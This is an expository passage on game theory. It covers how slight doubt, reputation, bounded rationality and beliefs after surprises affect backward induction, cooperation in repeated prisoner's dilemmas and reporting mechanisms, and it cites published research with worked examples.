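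If a lying buyer takes the offer with probability a, a challenge gives the seller 50a − 25(1 − a) on average. This is more than the 10 she gets by letting the lie pass only if a is above 7/15. If more than 8/15 of liars would refuse out of anger, she should therefore let the lie pass. By backward induction, buyers who expect this can lie safely.

In the published version of this research, *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) report that large fines provoked retaliation against legitimate challenges, and that this severely limits what such mechanisms can do. They then extended the players' payoffs to include a desire to return kindness and unkindness. The extended model explained how people had behaved, and they used it to design the Retaliatory-Seller Mechanism (named in their *Online Appendix*), which produced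 high rates of truth-telling and efficiency. The original contract failed because it left anger out of the payoffs, and backward induction was useful again once the designers included it.

### Reporting at the same time

Maskin suggested to Aghion and colleagues that real parties may do better than their subjects, because people who write a contract together can discuss how they mean to use it and may come to trust each other's good sense. The Melbourne students had no part in the design and never spoke to their partners. Aghion and colleagues accept the point and suggest testing it.

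Other designers have tried to make trust less important. Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023) propose two-stage "simultaneous report mechanisms" in *Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work*. These can implement any rule when the players know the facts, and Chen and colleagues prove that they still work when the players have small doubts about the facts.

This is consistent with the theorem about slight doubt because the players reason differently. Moore and Repullo's mechanism needs players to keep believing in each other's rationality even after a move that a rational player would not have made. Chen and colleagues use a weaker solution concept called initial rationalisability, which requires players to be rational, and to expect rationality from one another, only at the start of the game. After a surprise they may believe anything. The buyer in the bad equilibrium justified his threat with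 a convenient belief after a surprise. Such a belief cannot undo a mechanism that gives the right outcome under every belief that initial rationalisability allows.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the simultaneous report mechanism worked well whether people's knowledge was certain or noisy. It produced more truth-telling and more efficient outcomes than several earlier mechanisms, and people were willing to use it when given the choice.

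## Doubt about the last round or about the other player

Slight doubt about the quality of a good can make a reporting mechanism fail. Doubt can also undermine the prediction that players defect in every round of a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. That prediction assumes that the players know which round is last, know what the other player wants, and always choose their best strategy. Game theorists have relaxed each assumption, and in long games even small changes allow cooperation.

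### When there is no last round

Suppose another round follows each round of the prisoner's dilemma with probability d, however many rounds the players have already played. Both use the grim strategy. A player who keeps cooperating expects a total of

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d).

A player who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + d/(1 − d) on average. Cooperating is at least as good if

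d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

The threat to defect for ever is credible because, once each player expects the other to defect in every round, neither can do better than to defect too. Mutual cooperation is therefore subgame perfect whenever d is at least one half.

With d = 1/2, the players can cooperate even though the game lasts only two rounds on average. They cannot cooperate in a game of exactly 1,000 rounds, because backward induction can start from a round that both players know to be the last. The game with d = 1/2 has no such round, and a player who reaches round 1,000 faces the same prospects as a player in round 1.

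A random end does not by itself prevent backward induction, as Rasmusen points out. Suppose d is 0.99 but the game never goes beyond round 1,000. Only about one game in 23,000 gets that far, but both players would defect in round 1,000 if they reached it. They would therefore defect in round 999 too, and so on back to the first round.

Removing the last round is not always enough to stop the induction either. Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, describe a prisoner's dilemma that can go on for ever, with a probability of another round that starts close to 1 and falls towards one half without reaching it. Mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection 0, and a lone defector gets x. Cooperation under the grim strategy requires a continuation probability of at least 1 − 2/x. If x is 4, this threshold is one half, so the players can always cooperate. If x is 5, it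 is 0.6, and from some round onwards cooperation is impossible. The players can work out when that happens and reason backwards from there, so they defect from the beginning. The induction therefore needs only a date after which play is settled whatever has happened before, which need not be a last round.

Without such a date, the theory no longer predicts just one outcome. Defecting in every round is still an equilibrium for any d. If d is between 1/4 and 1/2, the players cannot cooperate in every round, but they can take turns defecting alone, again under the threat of permanent defection. Tit-for-tat is never subgame perfect with our payoffs. It deters a single defection only if d is at least 2/3, but after both players have defected, it requires them to keep defecting, and a player would gain by cooperating once if d is above 1/4.

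### When the players do not share the same deadline

Players can all know that a game will end and still be unable to carry out the induction. In *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012), one player learns the true number of rounds and the other learns a number that is five too low. Suppose the game has 25 rounds, so one player hears "25" and the other "20", and neither knows who has the true number. Each plans to cooperate until someone defects, and to be the first to defect only in a round they know is the last.

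When round 21 begins, the player who heard "20" knows that the game will end after round 25. Defecting in round 24 would give this player 5 + 1 = 6 from the last two rounds. Waiting until round 25 gives 3 + 5 = 8, because the other player still thinks the game may last 30 rounds and so cooperates in round 25. At that point, the player who heard "25" considers 25 and 30 rounds equally likely. From then on, this player gets 10 on average by cooperating and 5.5 by defecting. Mutual cooperation up to the second-to-last round is therefore a subgame-perfect outcome, and so is mutual defection throughout.

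A similar argument applies when each partner privately knows when they will leave. In *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024), the game ends when the first of two players exits. If their exit dates are independent, a player with one round left after the current one expects the other to have a later exit date, and so cooperates now to get the other to cooperate once more. Cooperation can therefore last until the final round if the players expect to stay long enough.

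This reasoning fails if the two dates are likely to coincide, because a partner with the same date will defect in the final round anyway. Let α be the probability that the dates are the same by design and not by chance. If cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, the simple trigger strategy works only for α below one half. But Salmi finds another equilibrium, in which players start to randomise as their own date approaches. A player who sees the partner cooperate then becomes more confident that the partner's date is later. For any α below 1, average payoffs in this equilibrium approach those of full cooperation as the expected length of the game grows. Backward induction works only when α is exactly 1, so that both players know the same date and know that they share it.

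Renault (1997), in *Privately Observed Time Horizons in Repeated Games*, reaches a similar conclusion when each player knows an upper limit on the game's length but thinks the other may overestimate it.

Abraham Neyman, a mathematician at the Hebrew University, asked how small the doubt can be. In *Cooperation in repeated games* (1999), he showed that cooperation can be an equilibrium even if the doubt about the number of rounds T is small in three ways:

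- The players always know T to within a fixed number of rounds. An earlier version, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, needed a margin of only one round.
- With probability 1 − ε, they know T exactly, and this knowledge is mutual to the order εT. For example, if ε is 0.01 and T is 1,000, everyone knows the length, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on for ten levels.
- The chance that T is far from its average is exponentially small.

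About ten levels are enough to justify defection in the last ten rounds, but the induction needs about 1,000 levels to reach the first of 1,000 rounds.

### A small chance of facing tit-for-tat

Now suppose the players know the length of the game, but Player 1 has doubts about Player 2. With probability p, Player 2 always follows tit-for-tat. Otherwise Player 2 is rational and has the usual payoffs.

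If there are two rounds, Player 1 defects in the second. A rational Player 2 defects in both, because nothing Player 2 does can change Player 1's last move. Player 1 only has to choose between cooperating and defecting in the first round.

| Player 1's plan | Against tit-for-tat | Against a rational player | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, then defect | 3 + 5 = 8 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 7p + 1 |
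| Defect twice | 5 + 1 = 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 4p + 2 |

Cooperating first is at least as good if p is at least one third.

A smaller p can be enough in longer games. Compared with always defecting, Player 1 loses only 1 by trusting a rational player who defects from the start, because Player 1 can defect afterwards. Trusting a tit-for-tat player gains 2 for each round after the first. If a rational Player 2 would defect in all T rounds, Player 1 does better by cooperating until Player 2 defects or the last round arrives, and then defecting, than by always defecting, as long as p is above 1/(2T − 1). This threshold is 1/19 for ten rounds and 1/199 for a hundred.

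But a rational Player 2 would not defect in every round. In a three-round game, Player 2 could imitate tit-for-tat by cooperating first, then defect when Player 1 cooperates again, earning 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 instead of the 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 from defecting at once. Player 1 can also exploit tit-for-tat, which forgives a defection as soon as the other player cooperates again. Against an opponent who plays tit-for-tat with probability p and otherwise imitates it in this way, cooperating twice and then defecting earns Player 1 7p + 4, while defecting, cooperating and defecting earns 4p + 6. Player 1 therefore cooperates in the first round only if p is at least 2/3, so adding one round has made early cooperation harder.

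Cooperation does win out over longer horizons. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, proved that in every sequential equilibrium, the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on p but not on the length of the game. With our payoffs, the main steps are these:

1. If Player 2 ever makes a move that tit-for-tat would not make, both players know that Player 2 is rational. They then defect in every remaining round, by ordinary backward induction.
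2. Player 1 can always choose to cooperate until Player 2 defects. If Player 1 has just cooperated and n rounds remain, this earns at least 3n against tit-for-tat and at least n − 1 against a rational player.
3. A rational Player 2 who keeps imitating tit-for-tat ends up at most 5 behind Player 1.
4. By breaking the imitation, Player 2 can get at most 5 now and 1 in each later round. If more than 6/p + 2 rounds remain, Player 2 does better to continue.

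If p is one in a hundred, 6/p + 2 is 602. In a game of 10,000 rounds, a rational Player 2 therefore behaves exactly like a tit-for-tat player in more than 9,000 of them. During this time Player 1 learns nothing about Player 2 and in effect faces tit-for-tat. If Player 1 defects and then returns to cooperation, the two rounds give at most 5 + 0, compared with 3 + 3 from cooperating in both, so Player 1 defects only a limited number of times. In equilibria that cannot be improved for one player without hurting the other, all defections come near the end. The bounds are loose. In an example with a near-certain tit-for-tat opponent, Kreps and colleagues find that their formula allows for defection in the last ten rounds, although Player 1 should defect only in the last one.

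A small doubt therefore leaves the old prediction unchanged in a short game. With two rounds, any p below one third is small enough. But however small p is, the players cooperate most of the time if the game is long enough.

The doubt can also be Player 2's. Suppose Player 1 knows that Player 2 is rational, but Player 2 is not sure that Player 1 knows this. Player 2 then imitates tit-for-tat, hoping to deceive Player 1, and Player 1 pretends to be deceived because both gain from it. Kreps and colleagues show that the same happens with higher-level doubts, such as when Player 1 is unsure whether Player 2 knows that Player 1 knows Player 2 is rational.

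Kreps and colleagues also consider players who may prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. If only one player's payoffs are in doubt, both still defect throughout. If both players' payoffs are in doubt, cooperation until the last few rounds is an equilibrium, but so are outcomes without lasting cooperation. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed in 1986 that in a long game, a small chance of a suitably irrational player can support almost any average payoffs above the minmax level. Benoît and Krishna found that a single kind of irrational player, who is indifferent between all outcomes, can support all of these payoffs. The cooperative result therefore depends heavily on the choice of tit-for-tat as the only alternative to a rational player.

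### The chain store's reputation

The same idea gives Selten's chain store a reason to fight. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, assume that the competitors believe there is a small probability p that the store prefers fighting to cooperating. This removes the premise that everyone knows the store would cooperate in the last town.

With Selten's payoffs, a competitor stays out if p is above (1/2)ⁿ, where n is the number of towns left to decide, including the competitor's own. If p is one in ten and there are 20 towns, the first 17 competitors stay out. An ordinary chain store, which would rather cooperate, then expects a total payoff of 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91, compared with 40 in Selten's solution. The value of p needed to keep out the first competitor halves with each additional town, and with 20 towns it is only about one in a million.

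An ordinary store would fight an early entrant because cooperating would reveal its type, and every later competitor would then enter. Near the end it has less to protect, so it fights only some of the time. In town 18, where the first competitor enters, the ordinary store fights with probability one third. If the next competitor sees a fight, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the store likes fighting from 0.1 to

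0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × ⅓) = 0.25.

With two towns left, that is just enough to make the next competitor indifferent between entering and staying out. Fighting in town 18 costs the store money but may keep that competitor away.

In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, Milgrom and Roberts (1981) obtain similar behaviour from competitors who suspect that the store follows a fixed rule, such as always fighting. They point to the "fighting ships" that shipping companies used against new rivals in the early twentieth century, though they admit that it is hard to tell whether the aim was to deter others. They also find that the competitors' strategies need not approach Selten's solution as the doubt shrinks to zero. Fights become rarer, but the probability that a fight deters the next competitor need not fall to zero.

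### Players who accept almost the best payoff

Backward induction also assumes that players take every gain, however small. Roy Radner relaxed this assumption in a 1980 article, reprinted as *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (2009). In an ε-equilibrium, no player acting alone can raise their average payoff per round by more than a small amount ε. A perfect ε-equilibrium meets this condition in every subgame, with the gain still averaged over the whole game.

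If both players use the grim strategy for T rounds, the best deviation is to defect in the last round, which gains 2 in total, or 2/T per round. If the players ignore gains of up to 0.01 per round, full cooperation is a perfect ε-equilibrium in any game of at least 200 rounds. Radner himself applies the idea to firms that choose how much to produce. If the industry lasts long enough compared with the number of firms, the firms can sustain a cartel for any given length of time. If there are many firms and the industry is short-lived, every ε-equilibrium is close to the competitive outcome.

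Over 10,000 rounds, a tolerance of 0.01 per round lets a player pass up a total of 100. Benoît and Krishna therefore also limit the total gain that players ignore, and find that a fixed limit, which does not grow with the length of the game, is enough for a folk theorem. In our example the limit is 2. But a player who passes up 2 in the last round takes 3 when 5 is available, which is hard to call a slight imprecision. If players ignored only total gains of less than 1 and did not randomise, they would defect in the last round, and the induction would start again.

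Even this objection has little force in games with a continuous range of actions, such as prices or quantities. Firms can raise prices so slightly that undercutting gains almost nothing. Any positive tolerance then gives the players a choice between two endings, and they can use the better one as a reward in earlier rounds, as in the game with L, M and R. Benoît and Krishna attribute the results on irrational players to the same cause. Even a penny can support collusion in a long enough game if the firms receive it at the end only when they agree on how to split it.

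### Players with limited memory

A player can maximise exactly and still be unable to carry out every strategy. Neyman modelled such players as finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states. The current state determines the machine's action and, together with the opponent's action, its next state. Always defecting takes one state. Tit-for-tat and the grim strategy take two, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

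Against a grim player in a game of 100 rounds, the only profitable deviation is to cooperate 99 times and then defect. A machine needs 100 states for this, because it must be in a different state in every round up to and including the defection. If a machine with 99 states defects, it must first do so by round 99. Defecting in round 99 gains 2 in that round but loses 2 in the last, so it is not profitable. If both players have at least two and at most 99 states, the grim strategy is therefore a best reply to itself, and when both play it they cooperate in every round.

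In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), Neyman showed that cooperation is possible when the players must use finite automata, even if the automata have many more states than the game has rounds. His *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* states that, for any whole number k and any long enough game of T rounds, if both automata have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, some mixed-strategy equilibrium gives payoffs within 1/k of full cooperation. Later work, including *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, found that it is enough to limit one player's memory in this way.

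The limit on states stops mattering when it grows exponentially with the number of rounds, because the machines can then carry out every strategy. For a 20-round prisoner's dilemma, about a million states are enough, one for each sequence of moves the other player could have made so far. The equilibrium payoffs are then those of the ordinary repeated game, and both players defect in every round.

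## What the players must believe about each other

Cooperation remains possible if a player has doubts about the last round, the other player's payoffs or how carefully the other player chooses. Suppose instead that both players know the game, both are rational, and each knows that the other is. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether these players must follow backward induction, because backward induction relies on how a player would respond to a move that, according to the solution, nobody makes.

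### The second move of the centipede game

In the four-move centipede game, each step of backward induction needs a further layer of knowledge.

| What is true | What follows |
|---|---|
| A. Player 2 is rational | Player 2 takes at move 4 |
| B. Player 1 is rational and knows A | Player 1 takes at move 3 |
| C. Player 2 is rational and knows B | Player 2 takes at move 2 |
| D. Player 1 is rational and knows C | Player 1 takes at move 1 |

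Now suppose that Player 2 also knows D. Player 2 is then certain that Player 1 will take at move 1. If Player 1 passes instead, something that Player 2 thought they knew is false. In their lecture slides, Pacuit and Roy (2012, in *Epistemic Game Theory*) discuss a three-move game of this kind and see two explanations for the pass. Either the first player made an irrational move, or the first player doubts something about the second.

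Player 2's choice depends on why Player 1 passed at move 1. Taking at move 2 gives Player 2 $0.80. Passing gives $3.20 if Player 1 passes again at move 3, and $0.40 if Player 1 takes there. Player 2 should therefore pass if the chance that Player 1 passes again is above one in seven, and Player 1 might well do so after already making one inexplicable pass.

Player 1 can foresee this. Taking at move 1 gives Player 1 $0.40, while passing gives $0.20 if Player 2 then takes and $1.60 if Player 2 passes. Passing is better if the probability that Player 2 passes is above one in seven. So Player 1's reason for taking at once depends on what Player 2 would conclude from a pass, even though the same reasoning implies that Player 1 will not pass.

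### Aumann's theorem

The mathematician Robert Aumann gave the best-known defence of backward induction in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995). His model, which Apt and Simon set out in detail, has these premises:

1. The game is finite and has perfect information, and no relevant ties, so that backward induction has a single solution.
2. There is a set of possible states of the world. Each state fixes a complete strategy for every player, including actions at positions that play does not reach in that state.
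3. At the start, each player can tell some states apart but not others. A player knows a fact if it holds in every state that the player cannot tell from the true one. What a player knows is therefore always true.
4. Players know their own strategies.
5. A player is rational at a position if the player does not know of any other strategy that would give a higher payoff from there on.
6. Every player is rational at all of their positions, whether or not play reaches them. Aumann calls this substantive rationality.
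7. Premise 6 is common knowledge at the start of play: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

The conclusion is that play follows the backward induction path.

The proof works back from the end. At a last decision, the best action doesn't depend on what anyone else does, so a player who is rational there plans to take it, and everyone knows this. The mover at the decision before therefore knows which outcome each action would lead to. These outcomes give the mover different payoffs, so planning any action but the best would mean knowingly choosing a worse strategy. The same reasoning applies at each earlier decision, back to the first move. Capretta's *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality* proves the theorem in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof.

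Premise 5 is a weak assumption, since it only requires players to avoid strategies that they know to be worse. The argument depends mostly on premise 6. Without it, nothing would rule out the incumbent's empty threat in the entry game, because if everyone knows that the entrant will stay out, the incumbent never has to move and so never makes an irrational move.

Aumann calls the weaker requirement, that players are rational at the positions they actually reach, material rationality. In *On the Centipede Game*, Aumann (1998) proves that common knowledge of material rationality is enough to produce the backward induction outcome in the centipede game, though not in every game. Suppose move 3 is the latest move the game could reach under this common knowledge. At move 2, Player 2 would know that Player 1 was about to take and leave Player 2 with $0.40. Player 2 could get $0.80 by taking at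 move 2, so passing would be irrational and the game could not reach move 3. The same argument rules out every other move after the first, so the game ends at move 1.

This proof judges players by what they know when they move. To show why that matters, Aumann describes a three-move version with three states:

| State | Player 1's strategy | Player 2's strategy |
|---|---|---|
| α | Pass at move 1, take at move 3 | Pass |
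| β | Take at move 1, pass at move 3 | Pass |
| γ | Take at move 1, pass at move 3 | Take |

At the start, Player 2 cannot tell α from β. Since Player 1 would pass at move 3 in state β, Player 2 does not yet know that passing at move 2 is a mistake. If we judged rationality only by what the players know at the start, both would be materially rational in every state, and in state α both would pass at their first turns. But once Player 1 has passed, Player 2 knows that the state is α and that passing loses money.

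### Stalnaker's counterexample

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker concluded the opposite in the 1990s, that common knowledge of rationality does not imply backward induction. Halpern later illustrated the result with a three-move game in which the players want the same thing.

| Move | Who moves | Payoffs if the mover stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | 2, 2 |
| 2 | Player 2 | 1, 1 |
| 3 | Player 1 | 0, 0 |
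| – | Nobody stops | 3, 3 |

By backward induction, nobody stops and each player gets 3. Now suppose everyone knows that player 1 will stop at once but would pass at move 3 if the game got there, and that player 2 would stop at move 2.

Player 2's plan to stop at move 2 can be rational, even though Player 2 starts out knowing that Player 1 would pass at move 3. Suppose that a pass at move 1 would shake this confidence, because Player 2 was certain that Player 1 would stop there. Player 2 would then have to choose between a sure 1 and an uncertain 3 or 0, and stopping is reasonable if Player 2 puts the chance of a pass at move 3 below one third. Player 1 knows that Player 2 would react in this way, so it is also rational for Player 1 to stop at once, for 2 instead of 1. Each player would be rational at every position, and this is common knowledge, yet they end up with 2 each.

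Both theorems are correct. In *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, Halpern (2016) traced the conflict to two ways of interpreting what a player would do at a position that play never reaches. Aumann judges the player's plan for that position by what the player knows at the start. By that standard, Player 2 is irrational at move 2, because she knows at the start that passing would lead to a payoff of 3. Stalnaker judges the plan by what the player would know on reaching the position.

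Making Stalnaker's idea precise requires a rule for how the players' state changes when play reaches an unexpected position. Pacuit and Roy list three conditions: play reaches the position in the new state, nothing changes if the position was going to be reached anyway, and everyone's strategy from that position on stays the same. These conditions restrict what players would do but not what they would think. Halpern adds a fourth condition, that after a surprise a player may consider a later course of play possible only if the player considered it possible before. With this condition, Stalnaker's kind of rationality also leads to backward induction. Player 2 violates it in the example, having been sure at the start that Player 1 would pass at move 3.

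The dispute is therefore about belief revision, meaning how people change their beliefs when something they had ruled out happens. Stalnaker's account better fits a real Player 2, who has just been wrong about Player 1 and has reason to doubt other beliefs too. But his example shows only that Player 2 can rationally lose confidence, not that Player 2 must. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015, revised June 2025) still gives both answers and links each to a different view of how players revise their beliefs.

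### The critics and Aumann's replies

*Backward induction in games* singles out critics who had raised the difficulty before Aumann's paper appeared. The British economist Ken Binmore argued in 1987 that rational players would not necessarily keep to their backward induction strategies after someone had departed from the solution. If so, a player may have a good reason to depart from it.

Aumann thinks this argument is unsound. His theorem assumes common knowledge only at the start of play, and does not require it to hold after a player passes. His result on the centipede game also avoids the issue, because the proof relies only on moves that the players actually make and on what happened before the last move that could be reached.

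This reply protects the theorem, but the critics can still reasonably question its premise. In state α of the three-move game, Player 2 learns Player 1's plan by watching Player 1 move. Before move 1 of the ordinary game, Player 1 has no such evidence, yet must be certain how Player 2 would respond to a move that Player 2 is certain not to see. It is hard to see how Player 1 could have that certainty.

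Philip Reny showed that common knowledge of rationality can hold at every position only if the solution passes through every position. In the centipede game, the solution ends the game at move 1, so common knowledge of rationality cannot hold at move 2. Aumann's theorem does not require it to hold there, so Reny's result does not contradict the theorem. The result limits what players could still believe about each other after an unexpected move.

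The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri pointed out that the players can know too much. Statements A to D are consistent and are enough for Player 1 to take at once, but if Player 2 also knows D, the same reasoning breaks down at move 2. *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge* therefore argues that the method needs only a limited number of layers of knowledge, not common knowledge of rationality. Longer games need more layers. In the 100-move centipede game, the reasoning uses 99 layers of knowledge on top of the last player's rationality. Backward induction is then consistent, but only if the players know exactly the right amount about each other.

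Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden made a related argument about the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma in 1989. Players who start out believing that the others are rational need not still believe it after someone cooperates. With our payoffs, suppose there are three rounds and Player 1 cooperates in the first while Player 2 defects as expected. Player 2 might conclude that Player 1 plays tit-for-tat. Against tit-for-tat, Player 2 does best to cooperate in the second round and defect in the third, which gives 0 + 5 = 5 instead of the 1 + 1 = 2 from defecting in both. Player 1 can then defect in the second and third rounds and get 0 + 5 + 1 = 6, compared with 3 from defecting throughout. Cooperating first is rational if Player 1 thinks the probability that Player 2 will draw this conclusion is above one quarter.

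This looks like the reputation argument of Kreps and colleagues, but their Player 1 has a doubt from the beginning, while here nobody doubts anything until the first move. Aumann's theorem does not cover the game, because the players move simultaneously within each round, but he could give the same answer. If Player 1 knows at the start that Player 2 will defect in every round whatever happens, cooperating cannot raise Player 1's payoff.

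### Believing in rationality only at the start

In 1997 the economist Elchanan Ben-Porath studied what we can still predict if players' beliefs may change after a surprise. He used the weakest natural assumption, that at the start every player is certain that the others are rational, certain that the others are certain of this, and so on. Players may still be mistaken about what the others believe, and after a surprise a player may believe anything.

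In the four-move centipede game, this allows the following:

- Player 2 expects Player 1 to take at once. After a pass, Player 2 would conclude that Player 1 always passes, and would therefore pass at move 2 and wait for the $3.20 at move 4.
- Player 1 guesses that Player 2 thinks this way. Player 1 passes at move 1, plans to take at move 3, and gets $1.60.

Player 2 does not doubt Player 1's rationality at the start, but wrongly believes that Player 1 expects a take at move 2. Both players choose rationally given their beliefs, and the game ends at move 3.

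The game cannot reach move 4. If Player 1 passes at move 1, Player 1 must think that Player 2 might pass, since otherwise taking at once would be better. Player 2's pass therefore does not surprise Player 1, who still believes that Player 2 is rational and would take at move 4. So Player 1 takes at move 3.

Ben-Porath's general rule is to delete all weakly dominated strategies once and then keep deleting strictly dominated ones. In the centipede game, this removes Player 2's strategy of always passing and then Player 1's. It stops there because waiting until move 4 is only weakly worse for Player 2 than taking at move 2. The two give the same payoff if Player 1 takes at once. Repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies would continue to the backward induction path.

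### Holding on to the belief

In that example, Player 2 stopped believing that Player 1 was rational, although Player 1 could rationally have passed in the hope that Player 2 would pass too. In *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002) assume that people first look for a rational explanation for a move. A player strongly believes something if they believe it at the start and keep believing it until the evidence contradicts it.

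Under common strong belief in rationality, players strongly believe that the others are rational, strongly believe that the others are rational and also hold this strong belief, and so on. When a move contradicts the highest layer of belief, they fall back on the next one down and keep it for as long as they can. They therefore always credit the others with the most sophisticated reasoning that fits what they have seen.

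In the centipede game, a pass at move 1 contradicts the highest layer, because a fully sophisticated Player 1 would have expected Player 2 to take at move 2. But it fits a Player 1 who is rational, believes that Player 2 would take at move 4, and hopes that Player 2 will pass at move 2. That Player 1 would take at move 3, so Player 2 takes at move 2. Player 1 foresees this and takes at move 1.

Strong belief also solves Stalnaker's game. If Player 1 passes at move 1 and then stops at move 3, Player 1 gets 0, while stopping at once would have given 2. A rational Player 1 therefore passes at move 1 only with the intention of passing again at move 3. Player 2 should therefore pass, and both get 3.

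Reasoning of this kind, which uses a player's past moves to predict their later ones, is called forward induction. It can reject equilibria that are subgame perfect, as the next game shows. Player 1 can stay out, in which case each player gets 2, or enter. After entry, both choose at the same time, with these payoffs:

| | Player 2 chooses L | Player 2 chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses T** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
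| **Player 1 chooses B** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

In one subgame-perfect equilibrium, the players would choose B and R after entry, so Player 1 stays out. But if Player 1 enters and then chooses B, Player 1 gets at most 1, less than the 2 from staying out. If Player 1 enters and Player 2 still believes that Player 1 is rational, Player 2 must expect T and choose L. So Player 1 enters and gets 3.

Battigalli and Siniscalchi warn that the argument works only if the model includes every belief the players could have. If it leaves out a Player 1 who expects L, it removes the only rational explanation for entering. Player 2 then concludes from entry that Player 1 is irrational, and may as well choose R.

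Common strong belief in rationality provably leads to the backward induction outcome in games with perfect information where no player gets the same payoff at two different ends. In 2012 Pacuit and Roy called this the dominant view of what justifies backward induction. But the players' strategies can differ from the backward induction strategies, as a game from Reny shows.

| Move | Who moves | Payoffs if the mover stops |
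|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | 3, 0 |
| 2 | Player 2 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | Player 1 | 2, 1 |
| 4 | Player 2 | 0, 3 |
| – | Nobody stops | 4, 0 |

By backward induction, the mover stops at every move. At move 2, for example, Player 2 expects Player 1 to stop at move 3, and so prefers to stop and get a payoff of 2 rather than pass and get 1.

Under strong belief, Player 2 looks for a rational reason why Player 1 passed at move 1 and gave up a sure 3. Player 1 cannot have planned to stop at move 3, which would give only 2, so Player 1 must be aiming for the 4 at the end. Player 2 therefore expects Player 1 to pass at move 3, and plans to pass at move 2 and stop at move 4 for a payoff of 3. Player 1 still stops at move 1, because passing could now bring at most 2. The outcome is the same as under backward induction, but Player 2's strategy is different and rests on the opposite prediction about move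 3.

### Looking only ahead

To get the backward induction strategies as well, we need players who infer nothing from past moves. Perea (2014), in *Belief in the opponentsʼ future rationality*, assumes that at every stage players believe their opponents will choose rationally from then on, believe that their opponents believe this, and so on. Players need not believe that earlier moves were rational.

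In Reny's game, Player 2 sees no need to explain Player 1's pass at move 1. At move 3, a rational Player 1 would stop and get 2 rather than pass and get 0, because Player 2 would stop at move 4. Player 2 therefore stops at move 2, as in the backward induction solution. Player 2 also takes at move 2 in the centipede game, expecting Player 1 to take at move 3, but passes in Stalnaker's game, expecting Player 1 to pass at move 3.

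The assumption avoids Reny's impossibility result, because a pass at move 1 cannot contradict a belief about moves 2, 3 and 4. In *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, Balkenborg and Winter worked within Aumann's framework and found that the condition for backward induction is that each player knows the players are rational at later positions, but not necessarily at earlier ones. Bonanno gives a version without strategies that describes only the moves players make and what they believe at each point.

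Backward induction requires players to expect rational play even from someone who has just acted irrationally. Battigalli and De Vito (2021) justify this expectation in *Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games* by separating what players plan from what they do. Whatever has happened so far, their players believe that everyone plans optimally, that everyone will follow their plan from now on, and that everyone else believes the same. If Player 1 passes at move 1, the others therefore believe that Player 1 planned to take but slipped. Moves cannot refute beliefs about how others think, so the players never have to give these beliefs up. In games with perfect information and no relevant ties, the three beliefs together lead to the backward induction strategies. Selten's perfect equilibrium also explains unexpected moves as accidental mistakes.

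A surprise can also have a cause that does not affect later play. In Perea's *Minimal Belief Revision leads to Backward Induction* (2004), players keep believing that their opponents choose optimally, but after a surprise they change, as little as possible, their beliefs about what the opponents want. In Reny's game, Player 2 might conclude that Player 1 likes stopping at once less than expected, while the other payoffs stay the same, so Player 2's prediction for move 3 does not change.

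All of these explanations become less plausible as surprises accumulate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out. In a 100-move centipede game, suppose Player 2 thinks that Player 1 slips once in a hundred turns, and also allows a one in a million chance that Player 1 likes to pass. Five accidental passes have a probability of one in ten billion, so after the fifth pass the second explanation is about 10,000 times as likely as the first, and a Player 2 who still expects Player 1 to take next time is ignoring the evidence. *Common belief in future and restricted past rationality* (2020) takes a middle position, in which players also believe that their opponents' earlier moves were rational in a limited sense.

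### Choosing an assumption for a reporting stage

Players often have to report after a move that would not occur in equilibrium. In the sale with a challenge, for example, if the buyer says "20" about a good worth 70, the seller should challenge him only if he is likely enough to accept the new offer.

The contract can fail if the players believe in each other's rationality only at the start. A seller who was certain of hearing the truth may decide after a lie that the buyer is confused and would refuse the offer, and so leave the lie unchallenged. Chen and colleagues' simultaneous report mechanism avoids this problem.

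Either stronger assumption restores truth-telling. A seller with strong belief can explain the lie, because a rational buyer might have hoped to escape a challenge. She therefore still expects him to prefer 20 to −25. A seller who believes in future rationality expects the same without asking why he lied. Both assumptions fail if the cause of the lie persists, for instance if the buyer is spiteful and will refuse the offer to hurt her. Neither assumption fits the buyers in the Melbourne experiment, who expected many more foolish challenges than sellers made.

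If reporting is dominant, as in our prisoner's dilemma with a reward for true reports, a player can decide to report without any beliefs about the defector, but players still need beliefs about each other in later rounds. A player who has just seen the other defect, against the other's own interest, may wonder whether the other will report in the next round. If the chance of a report falls below two thirds, a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. Cooperation resumes if the players believe that everyone will play rationally from then on, but it may not if they treat the defection as a sign of general confusion.

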